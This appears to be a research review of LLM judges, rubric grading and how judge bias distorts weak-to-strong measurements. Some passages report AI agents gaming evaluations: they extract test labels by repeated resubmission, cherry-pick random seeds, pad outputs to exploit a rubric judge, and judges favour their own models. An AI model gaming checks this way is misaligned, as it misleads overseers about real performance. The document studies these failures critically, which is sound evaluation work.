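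In a trial run, two judges made the same mistake about a criterion's wording. The HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a reply that consisted entirely of questions asking for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply should fail because it asked these questions, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, from another company, also marked it as met, without giving an explanation. A jury that included both judges would have two wrong votes on this easy case.

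### Where judges and people part ways

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among model judges with agreement among people on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated every answer, and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B judged the same answers.

Three people rated each answer, which makes a fair comparison possible. A judge will agree more closely with their average than with any one of them, because averaging removes some of their individual quirks. The table therefore always correlates one rater with one other.

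| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

Task quality measures whether the answer satisfied verifiable constraints. On this criterion, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On the other two, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the figures were 66% and 58%. Yet on those two, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, so someone who looked only at the first two columns would think that five judges could replace five people.

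They also tested larger juries, comparing each jury, and the third person as a benchmark, with the average of the other two people. The correlations here are approximate, converted from the angles they report. For acceptable language, the correlation was about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for five judges together. Extending the trend to an unlimited jury gives 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the third person. For hallucinations, the unlimited jury's correlation was within about 0.01 of the third person's.

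The remaining gap is small, and extrapolating from five judges can't show that adding more would never close it. But the comparison favours the jury, since it measures a panel against one person. On task quality, two judges were enough to outperform that person.

Self-preference doesn't seem to explain the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether two judges favoured answers from their own model families in a related set of health answers, and found no effect. The contrast between objective and subjective criteria rests on a single objective criterion, so it needs replicating. Still, it is encouraging for rubrics about specific facts and discouraging for criteria about tone or style, on which Pan and colleagues' judges also did worse.

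### Different kinds of judge, same errors

Judges may make the same mistakes because they work in the same way, so a jury may need a model that works differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two models of this kind, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These "decision models" read a response with its whole rubric and return a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any reasoning.

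The team compared them with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, all from benchmarks with human verdicts. Most of the criteria required a level on a scale. From each of seven sets with such scales, the team took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts. Three language models judged these 84 cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

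Judges would repeat some errors even without shared errors on particular responses. If all judges tend to mark essays down, they will often choose the same low level. To estimate how much repetition this explains, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often each judge gave the same wrong level on other responses with the same criterion and the same human label. This predicted a rate of 50%, but judges repeated the errors nearly twice as often. For the Decider's most confident errors, the actual rate was 86.5% and the predicted rate was 48%.

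Some of these grades may have been wrongly counted as errors. Of Jev's 72 confident mistakes in sets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. Physicians also disagreed on many HealthBench cases, so a judge that sides with the minority may have good reason. The judges also read the researchers' own versions of the rubrics, which may have left out conventions that the human raters followed.

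A convention of that kind could explain why judges were strictest on the essays by English learners. In the human labels, 36% of the essay ratings were in the top two of five levels, compared with no more than about 4% for Jev and for each of the three language models. The Decider was also stricter than the raters, but much less so, and one version matched the labels about as often as a human rater did.

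Combining the judges hardly helped, and no jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. The team also had a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and pass the rest to one of the three language models. This beat the strongest single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the team chose the confidence cut-off using the test data. Such a system improves accuracy only if the first judge is confident and right in cases the second would get wrong, and there were few of these with Jev as the first judge. Using the vendors' higher-priced models changed little, since they repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors.

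### Errors that grow more alike as models improve

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this chance overlap much as kappa does. Their measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigned to each answer. Using this measure, they found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a separate study of more than 350 models that also found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even between models from different companies.

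Judges also favour models whose errors resemble their own, a bias much like self-preference. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. All nine showed this bias, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against known answers, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

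A judge can therefore be biased even when it is not one of the models being tested. Giving it an expert's reference answer should help, though in Krumdick and colleagues' study this reduced self-preference without removing it.

This problem is awkward for weak-to-strong experiments, where the student may be among the most capable models available. A judge of similar ability is the natural choice, but it is also the most likely to share the student's mistakes and mark them as correct. A weaker judge may share fewer of them but will make more mistakes of its own.

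## Rubrics for research plans, reports and agent work

The knowledge in a rubric matters most for the longest outputs, such as a research plan, a large body of code or a report on a hacked server, because an expert may need hours to grade one. The rubric's writer may already have done the work, or know how it should turn out.

### A rubric with hundreds of criteria

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents (models that run code and use tools over many steps) to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. An agent has to write all the code itself, without looking at the original authors' code, and supply a script that runs the experiments. The team then runs the script on a fresh machine, which helps to expose results that an agent has typed into a file.

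Each paper's rubric is a tree. At the top is the general requirement that the paper's main contributions have been reproduced, and each branch divides into narrower requirements until it reaches criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these criteria in total, with 69 in the smallest and 1,963 in the largest. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

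Suppose a tree has one branch for the code, with weight 1, and one for the experiment, with weight 2. The code branch has two equally weighted criteria and the agent meets one, so the branch scores 0.5. In the experiment branch, running the experiment has weight 1 and matching the paper's result has weight 3. The agent runs it but gets a different result, so this branch scores 0.25. The whole attempt scores (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) / 3, or about 0.33.

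Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. This took weeks per paper. They kept dividing requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The authors also clarified details that their papers had left out.

The judge grades one criterion at a time and is given the paper and the author's clarifications, so it has a reference as well as a rubric. If the agent's code is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten. It can therefore mark a criterion as failed when the agent met it in a file the judge did not read.

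### Accurate on results, less accurate on code

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared the judge's verdicts with their own. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over papers.

| Judge | All criteria | Code is correct | Code ran | Results match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
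| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

A human grader would cost about $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. The team chose o3-mini, calling it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert. They treated their own grades as correct, so the test can't show how much of the remaining error is disagreement that would also occur between two experts.

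The judges did best when they only had to compare an experiment's output with the paper's result, and worst when they had to read code and decide whether it correctly implemented a method. But the agents earned most of their credit for code. In its better setup, o1 earned 43% of the available credit for correct code, 4.5% for running it and nothing for matching results. Its score therefore depended almost entirely on the verdicts the judge was most likely to get wrong, and o3-mini's score of 0.94 for judging results made little difference.

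The F1 score also gives every criterion in a paper equal weight, although the final score weights them differently. In the largest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 criteria are about whether some piece of code ran, and most of them can count for very little. A judge could grade nearly all of those correctly and still distort the final score with a few mistakes on heavily weighted criteria. An F1 of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that the judge is useful, but it doesn't show how far off a final score is likely to be.

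These judges date from early 2025. Starace and colleagues expected that better judges would not need such detailed rubrics, and they tried having o3-mini score whole branches instead of single criteria. On one submission, this cut the cost to a tenth and hardly changed the score, but it worked badly in some other cases.

### A model graded by its earlier self

A research plan is harder to check than code because there is nothing to run. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write such plans without asking experts to grade any of them during training. Their method has four steps:

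1. Llama 4 Maverick reads a published paper and writes down the goal its authors faced, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a summary of the authors' solution. It does this up to three times per paper.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best version for each paper.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
4. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, as it was before training, grades the plans with the criteria and the summary in front of it. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of plan more likely.

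A model can learn from the grades of a copy of itself that knows no more than it does, because the copy has a rubric drawn from a paper whose authors had already solved the problem. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools, and one of its criteria requires a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions. A model might not think of that when writing a plan, but it can check whether a plan includes it. Goel and colleagues also argue that the grades needn't be right for every plan, as long as they push training in the right direction.

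The frozen copy also applies seven general guidelines. It counts a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan follows them, for example by being specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. Both the specific criteria and the general guidelines seem to matter. Training raised the share of criteria that a smaller model's plans met from 12% to about 30%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, but only to about 20% when either was left out.

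The team also penalised any plan over 750 words, so that the model couldn't raise its score just by writing more.

The most convincing evidence comes from 25 machine-learning experts, who compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's plan twice. On a ten-point scale, the average score was 7.9 for the trained model's plans and 7.3 for the original model's.

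Experts thought the trained model's plans addressed the requirements better in 77% of comparisons, but found them more feasible in only 36% and clearer to carry out in 44%.

The experts also considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. Some of the remaining criteria may describe the original authors' choices rather than what the goal required. For example, the rubric for tool instructions requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan that solved the problem another way would lose credit, just as a good answer can lose credit for differing from a reference.

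### Judges that are stricter than experts

Goel and colleagues then asked three stronger models to choose between the same pairs of plans and compared their choices with the experts' majority.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

The percentages are uncertain by about 10 points either way. A judge that always picked the trained model's plan would have matched 70% of the experts' individual choices, so even GPT-5's 75% is only 5 points higher. Majority voting did worse than GPT-5 alone.

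The judges did even worse on individual criteria, agreeing with the experts only 39% to 59% of the time. Nearly all of the disagreement was over criteria that the experts marked as met. The judges agreed with only 22% to 49% of those marks, compared with 89% to 98% of the experts' "not met" marks.

The experts usually passed a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, while the judges often failed it if the plan addressed it imperfectly. This is partly a difference in standards, which a clearer rubric might reduce. The judges also disagreed with each other about quality, with kappas around 0.6 on whether a plan covered everything in a criterion but below 0.35 on whether its reasoning was well justified.

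We can check whether the judges were equally strict with both models by using the reported agreement rates to estimate the share of criteria each judge passed for each model.

| Who graded | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' majority | 77.8% | 84.1% | +6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 25.5% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 29.3% | +4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6% | 39.9% | −0.7 |

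The level of GPT-5's scores was by far the furthest from the experts', but its estimate of the improvement from training was close to theirs. Gemini's scores were the closest in level but showed no improvement. With only 100 goals, some of this could be noise. Still, a team that chose its judge by agreement with the experts on individual criteria would have chosen Gemini and concluded that training had failed.

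Gemini's assessment of the trained model also depended on the grading format. When comparing whole plans on the full set of 685 test goals, Gemini chose the trained model's plan 80% of the time. Claude chose it only 52% of the time, although its grades by criteria had shown an improvement.

### Reports on a staged attack

Nobody carried out the research plans, so nobody knew which would have worked. In *SecRespond*, by contrast, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on investigating events that the team had staged, so the truth was known.

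Researchers attacked ten cloud servers over a real network and saved a copy of each server's disk. An agent gets the disk copy and the alerts from a security program. It has to report how the attackers got in, what they left behind and which weaknesses the server has, and then write a plan to repair the damage. Security experts designed 280 checkpoints for the ten servers. Three commercial models each judge whether the agent detected each problem and whether its plan deals with it.

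In one of the attacks, the intruder guesses a password, installs a cryptocurrency miner, and sets up three ways for it to restart. A checkpoint can name one of these, such as a scheduled task, so the judge only has to check whether the report mentions it. A judge can do this even if it could never have found the task on the disk, much as a judge in MultiChallenge could check a recipe for nuts without reading the whole conversation.

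This grading is easier than grading a research plan because the experts planned the attack and know what happened. The attack also left traces, so two experts should rarely disagree about whether a scheduled task exists, and a report that misses the task can't make up for it with a clever argument. We should therefore expect judges' grades to be much closer to experts' grades here than on open-ended research.

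Even within this benchmark, deciding whether a repair plan is complete takes more judgement than checking whether a report mentions a malicious file, which is nearly a factual question. All 23 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored higher on detection than on repair, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 points. The team attributes this to agents usually making the obvious first repair and neglecting the rest. That is plausible, but judges that were stricter about repairs than about detection would also widen the gap.

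Like a reference answer, a list of checkpoints can be incomplete, and an agent that found a weakness the experts didn't list would get no credit for it. So far, though, no agent has come close to completing the list. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, scored 72.4%, and no model found and repaired everything on any server.

### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics are expensive, so it would help if models could write them. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were good at summarising papers but couldn't produce reliable rubrics on their own. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to write rubrics.

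After initial training on model-written examples, their system writes eight rubrics for the same question. For each rubric, another model writes an answer designed to satisfy it. Each answer is then scored against all eight rubrics, and a rubric receives a reward mainly when its answer also does well under the other seven. For the ibuprofen question, an answer written to satisfy a rubric about kidney damage alone would do badly under rubrics that also cover bleeding, so the narrow rubric would receive a low reward.

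Training this way needs no expert labels, but it can't teach the system about anything that all eight rubrics omit. If none of them mentions bleeding, an answer that leaves it out loses no points. The eight rubrics may well share omissions because they come from the same model.

To test the results, Chen and colleagues used 700 questions from medicine, finance, law and research, each with an expert's rubric. Eight models answered each question. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the answers once with the expert's rubric and once with a generated one, and the team compared the two rankings. They then repeated the comparison with only the three answers that scored highest under the expert's rubric.

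The table shows the average Spearman rank correlation (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation) and how often the same answer came first under both the generated and the expert rubric.

| Rubric writer | Correlation, all eight | Same top answer, all eight | Correlation, best three | Same top answer, best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.17 | 11% | 0.02 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 14% | 0.16 | 36% |
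| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 22% | 0.17 | 42.5% |
| GenRubric-8B | 0.45 | 38% | 0.21 | 55% |
| GenRubric-14B | 0.46 | 36% | 0.18 | 53% |

Beating GPT-5.2 is an achievement for a model as small as GenRubric-8B. But its rubrics' agreement with the experts' rubrics falls by more than half when only good answers remain. The 55% for the top answer is higher than the 38%, but there are fewer answers to choose from, and guessing would get about a third right. GenRubric-8B's rubrics agreed with the expert's rubric on how two answers compare for fewer than half of the pairs among the best three.

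Some of this drop is unavoidable. The best three answers often have similar scores, so one changed verdict can reorder them, and two experts who wrote separate rubrics might rank them differently. Chen and colleagues had no second set of expert rubrics, so we don't know how much agreement to expect between experts. However, developers of strong models mostly need to compare good answers, so a generated rubric that only separates good answers from bad ones may be of little use to them.

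GenRubric may also lead in picking the top answer partly because its rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's. A short rubric often gives several answers the same score, and the team counts a failure if the answers tied for first include one that the expert's rubric doesn't rank top. A longer rubric produces fewer ties, even if its criteria are no better.

The test also doesn't show whether the judge applied either rubric correctly, because no human graded the answers. The results were much the same with another judge, GLM-5.2, and GenRubric-8B's correlation fell only from 0.45 to 0.44. So the findings aren't specific to one judge, but it is still unclear how well any of these rankings match the experts' own opinions of the answers.

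GenRubric-14B's correlation also varied by subject, at 0.65 on research questions and only 0.32 on medical ones. The planted errors showed that a medical rubric can easily omit something dangerous, so medicine is a poor place to replace expert rubrics with generated ones.

### Training a model on its own measuring stick

A rubric can be a fair test of a model until developers train the model on it. During training, the model produces many kinds of answers, and those that score well become more likely, including those that score well only because the judge made a mistake. Grading errors that were rare can then become common. For example, a judge that wrongly passes padded answers does little harm while few answers are padded, but training on its grades rewards padding.

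This happened in the study of research plans. The frozen copy's grades rose throughout training, but from about step 120 the grades from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, began to lag behind. When Goel and colleagues read the later plans, they found more superfluous detail, which may have led the frozen copy to grade the plans as more specific. They therefore used the version from step 100.

Goel and colleagues could detect the problem because they had a stronger judge that was not used in training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger judge, and the researchers accept that human experts would have to detect such problems.

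Farrow and colleagues, citing *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, link rubric training to a loss of accuracy. This loss is easy to miss because the answers also become more complete, so if the same rubric is used for the final score, the model will appear to have improved.

Hiding the rubric from the model, as PaperBench does, makes it harder for the model to aim at particular criteria during a test. This helps much less during training, because the model can learn what the judge rewards from the scores alone. Starace and colleagues did not test their judge against agents that deliberately try to fool it, which they left to future work.

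A new set of questions doesn't solve the problem if the rubrics have the same gaps and the judge has the same weaknesses. Someone has to check the trained model's outputs without relying on the rubrics or the judge. In the research-plan study, experts found the trained model's plans less feasible than the original model's, although the grades the frozen copy gave for efficiency had been going up.

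## Using anchored grades as gold labels in weak-to-strong experiments

In some weak-to-strong experiments, the student already writes long answers and a language model grades them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) is a good example of current practice because it also compares the judge's grades with grades from a newer judge and from people.

### An experiment with open-ended answers

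The weak supervisors were 3-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families, and the students were models from the same families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A student that simply imitates its supervisor's answers also picks up their faults. The team's method, ConG, therefore tries to get better answers out of the supervisor first:

1. The supervisor writes five answers to each prompt, and a separate scoring model picks the best and the worst. The supervisor learns to prefer the best. The team keeps a copy of the supervisor from before this training.
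2. The trained supervisor answers each prompt again, favouring words that it now finds much more likely than the earlier copy does. This exaggerates whatever it learned in step 1.
3. The student learns to imitate these new answers.
4. The student writes its own answers and learns to prefer the supervisor's answers from step 2 to them.

The team scored the students on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, which has 500. For each prompt, a version of GPT-4 compares the student's answer with a baseline model's and chooses the better one. The student's score is its win rate. The paper calls the baseline the "reference model", but its answers aren't reference answers in the sense used so far, because no expert has checked them and the student's task is to beat them. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge also wrote the baseline answers.

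The table shows average win rates for four of the eight versions of each student. Each average combines raw win rates with win rates adjusted for length or style.

| Version of the student | Qwen: GPT-4 | Qwen: GPT-5 | Qwen: people | Llama: GPT-4 | Llama: GPT-5 | Llama: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the untrained supervisor | 23.4 | 18.0 | 26.6 | 14.1 | 9.1 | 17.2 |
| No weak-to-strong training | 35.2 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 26.5 | 21.2 | 29.4 |
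| WeakTeacher, an earlier method | 43.5 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 32.6 | 27.3 | 35.4 |
| ConG | 52.7 | 47.3 | 55.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 | 44.1 |

Compared with GPT-4, GPT-5 scored the students about 5 points lower and people scored them about 3 points higher. All three judges ranked the eight versions in the same order, so the team concludes that ConG's gains don't depend on the judge.

The human check is hard to interpret because the paper describes it as a 10% human evaluation without explaining what the 10% covers. If people judged a tenth of the prompts, that would be about 80 from AlpacaEval 2 and 50 from Arena-Hard. The order of the versions held even when they were less than a point apart, which is surprising for so small a sample.

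Judges that rank methods in the same order can also differ on the size of the gaps between them. For Qwen, WeakTeacher achieved 47% of ConG's improvement over the original student according to GPT-4, 38% according to GPT-5 and 42% according to people. For Llama, the share was about 40% under all three. This share is calculated the same way as performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. Changing the judge could therefore move a PGR by about 10 percentage points without changing the ranking.

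The study reports no PGR of its own because it has no strong ceiling, which would have required gold labels for open-ended answers.

### PGR on tasks with fixed labels

A short search found no experiment that computes PGR from grades anchored by expert rubrics or reference answers, although one may exist. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an ambitious recent work on PGR, does not grade long answers either. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student from a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The student predicted which of two chat replies people prefer, or whether a solution to a maths or coding problem is correct. Each question has two possible answers and a label that existed before the experiment began.

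Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with a different set of chat preferences, it gained only half a point, which is within the noise.

The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. An agent would change its prediction on one test question, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether PGR rose. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest.

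If a judge replaces fixed labels, an agent could raise PGR without learning any labels, just by finding a kind of answer that the judge overrates and training the student to write it. The agent might do this unintentionally, because a method that exploits the judge would look like any other method that works.

### When a judge's errors cancel

A judge can make many errors without changing PGR at all. Suppose a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. Let *s* now stand for the judge's true-positive rate, the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met, and let *f* be its false-positive rate. The score that the judge reports is then:

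measured = s × true + f × (1 − true) = f + (s − f) × true

If *s* and *f* are the same for all three models, *f* drops out when one score is subtracted from another, and every difference shrinks by the same factor:

measured PGR = (s − f)(student − weak) / (s − f)(ceiling − weak) = true PGR

For example, suppose the true scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling are 40, 55 and 70, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.50. With a judge that has *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the measured scores are 48, 58.5 and 69. The supervisor's score is 8 points too high, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 30 points to 21, but PGR is 10.5/21, still 0.50.

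Weights and penalties don't affect this result as long as *s* and *f* are the same for every criterion. Even a judge with *s* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.9, which would rank the three models in reverse order, would give a PGR of 0.50. PGR therefore depends on whether the judge treats the models equally, and hardly at all on its accuracy. Random mistakes in a fixed set of test labels cancel for the same reason.

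The cancellation fails when the judge is more lenient with some models than with others. In the next table, the true scores are the same, but *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.3 for one or two of the models.

| Judge is more lenient with | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 48 | 58.5 | 69 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor only | 54 | 58.5 | 69 | 0.30 |
| Student only | 48 | 63 | 69 | 0.71 |
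| Ceiling only | 48 | 58.5 | 72 | 0.44 |
| Student and ceiling | 48 | 63 | 72 | 0.625 |

None of these judges changes the order of the three models, so a check on rankings would miss the problem.

It is often easier to think of the judge's error as a bonus, the number of points by which it overrates a model. The error in PGR is then:

measured PGR − true PGR = (student's bonus − weighted average of the other two bonuses) / measured gap

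The weight on the ceiling's bonus is the true PGR, and the weight on the supervisor's bonus is 1 minus the true PGR, so the two bonuses count equally when the true PGR is 0.5.

The PGR formula divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the same bonus to the student's grade inflates PGR more when the two are close. A 4-point bonus for the student alone raises a PGR of 0.50 to 0.63 if the gap is 30 points, and to 0.90 if it is 10. Both a 4-point bonus and a 10-point gap are plausible. GPT-5 overrated its own HealthBench replies by 4.6 points in Pombal and colleagues' study, and the six models that Dixit and Hosseini regraded on HealthBench Professional were at most 16 points apart.

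The differences between GPT-4's and GPT-5's grades in the ConG study were mostly harmless by this standard. GPT-5's grades were lower by 5.2 points for Qwen without weak-to-strong training, 5.4 points for Qwen with ConG, and 7.0 points for Qwen with WeakTeacher. The extra drop for WeakTeacher was less than 2 points, but it was enough to lower WeakTeacher's share from 47% to 38%.

### Clipped scores and criteria that are harder to judge

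A judge that is equally strict with every model can still distort PGR, because HealthBench replaces a negative average with 0, a step called clipping. Suppose three models have true scores of 5, 20 and 35, and a strict judge lowers each score by 15 points, to −10, 5 and 20. These scores still give the correct PGR of 15/30, or 0.50. Clipping raises the −10 to 0, which changes PGR to 5/20, or 0.25. A 15-point drop is realistic, since the strictest judge in the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench lowered the average reply's score by 22 points.

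Clipping can also make PGR undefined. If the supervisor, student and ceiling all have negative averages, they all score 0. Anyone who runs the benchmark can avoid this by calculating PGR from the unclipped averages.

A pass mark has a similar effect. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Its main judge, GPT-5.1, is much stricter than the physicians, so it probably fails many middling answers. The supervisor is likely to write more of those answers than the ceiling model does.

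The cancellation also requires either that the judge is equally accurate on every criterion or that the student's improvement is spread over the criteria in the same way as the ceiling's. Suppose half the criteria are about whether an answer covers the right topics, and the judge grades these perfectly. The other half are about whether its doses are safe, and on these the judge passes every safe dose but also 80% of the unsafe ones, whichever model wrote them.

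| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, true and judged | 40 | 70 | 70 | |
| Doses, true | 40 | 40 | 70 | |
| Doses, judged | 88 | 88 | 94 | |
| Average, true | 40 | 55 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Average, judged | 64 | 79 | 82 | 0.83 |

The student has learned to cover the right topics but still gives its supervisor's doses. The judge's grades reflect nearly all of the gain in topic coverage but little of the remaining gap on doses, so PGR is far too high. If the student had improved only on doses, its true average would still be 55, but PGR would be 0.17. The judge is equally lenient with all three models on each kind of criterion, so a test for favouritism towards one model would find none.

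### Why a judge may treat the three models differently

The student and the ceiling are copies of the same strong model with different training, so a judge related to that model may score both too highly. If it gives each of them 4 extra points and the supervisor none, PGR rises from 0.50 to 0.56 when the supervisor and ceiling are 30 points apart, and to 0.64 when they are 10 points apart. The distortion is smaller than when only the student gets extra points, because the ceiling's extra points partly offset the student's. If the supervisor is from the same model family too, as in the ConG study, the judge may raise all three scores equally, which would leave PGR unchanged.

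Training can create such a relation between models from different companies. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of each of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

The measure is how far a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers in the comparison. If its win rate is 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average.

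| Teachers compared | Excess, Mistral 7B copies | Excess, Qwen 2.5 14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Judges favoured models trained on their own answers whenever Gemini was one of the two teachers, but hardly at all when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, although they come from different companies. The main test used no human verdicts, so it shows that the judges disagreed, each favouring the models trained on its own answers, but not which judge was closer to the truth. Li and colleagues also found that the bias was larger for the smallest models, so a small weak supervisor trained on a judge's answers might benefit more from the bias than a large student would.

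Uneven errors can also arise when the student copies a mistake from its supervisor and loses no points because the rubric misses it. In the example with doses, if the rubric had no criteria on doses, the student would score 70 points, the same as the ceiling, and the PGR would be 1. The planted errors in Farrow and colleagues' study suggest that a rubric is likely to miss mistakes like wrong doses.

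The mistakes a student inherits may also be unusually hard for a judge to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make a related argument about AI agents that do safety research. Training on people's approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. The agents' errors may also be correlated, because the agents share weights and training data.

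They argue this but don't measure it, and their argument concerns human reviewers. But it applies at least as well when the judge is a model. If the team used a similar judge to train the supervisor, the supervisor's remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the judge accepts, and the student will learn those too.

A different problem arises if the ceiling model is trained on labels from the same judge that later tests it. Those labels contain the judge's mistakes, so the ceiling can learn to write whatever the judge overrates. In Goel and colleagues' work on research plans, the frozen judge's grades kept rising after a stronger judge's grades had begun to lag behind. If the judge overrates only the ceiling, by 4 points, a PGR of 0.50 drops to 0.44 over a 30-point gap and to 0.36 over a 10-point gap. Flawed labels may also make the ceiling actually worse than a model trained on experts' labels,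 and therefore a poor estimate of what the strong model can do.

In the standard design, the supervisor also learns from gold labels, so it too can pick up the judge's biases, and the student may then learn them from the supervisor. The net effect depends on how much each model learns to favor what the judge overrates, which nobody seems to have measured. Li and colleagues' figures don't settle this, because their small models learned to imitate the judge's answers instead of learning from its grades.

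### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

A team may train its own judge on expert verdicts, as Zheng and colleagues did for *ClinConsensus*. The training answers will usually come from existing models, but the judge will later have to grade answers from stronger ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such judges remain.

The team took questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro and from DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style maths problems. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to choose the correct one. They trained three judges with each of three methods, once on the weak group's answers and once on the strong group's.

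On the maths problems, every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong answers than on weak ones. Strong models' wrong answers may be harder to spot, but the training data also mattered, since judges trained on strong answers did better on the same test pairs in every case. The gain was small when judges learned only by imitating correct verdicts and larger when they also learned to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, reaching 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge, Mistral 24B.

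Judges trained on strong answers also graded weak answers about as well as judges trained on weak answers did. So retraining a judge on a stronger model's answers reduces its accuracy on older models' answers only slightly. Two of the three judges did nearly as well when the old judge was trained further on the new answers as when training started from scratch.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a judge trained on answers like the supervisor's would grade the supervisor more accurately than the student and the ceiling, which could push PGR in either direction. Suppose *s* − *f* falls from 0.7 to 0.6 for the two stronger models in the original example. PGR rises to 0.625 if the judge passes more of their failures (*f* = 0.3), but falls to 0.36 if it rejects more of their successes (*s* = 0.8). Singh and colleagues measured only how often judges chose the right answer from a pair, which can't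 distinguish between these cases.

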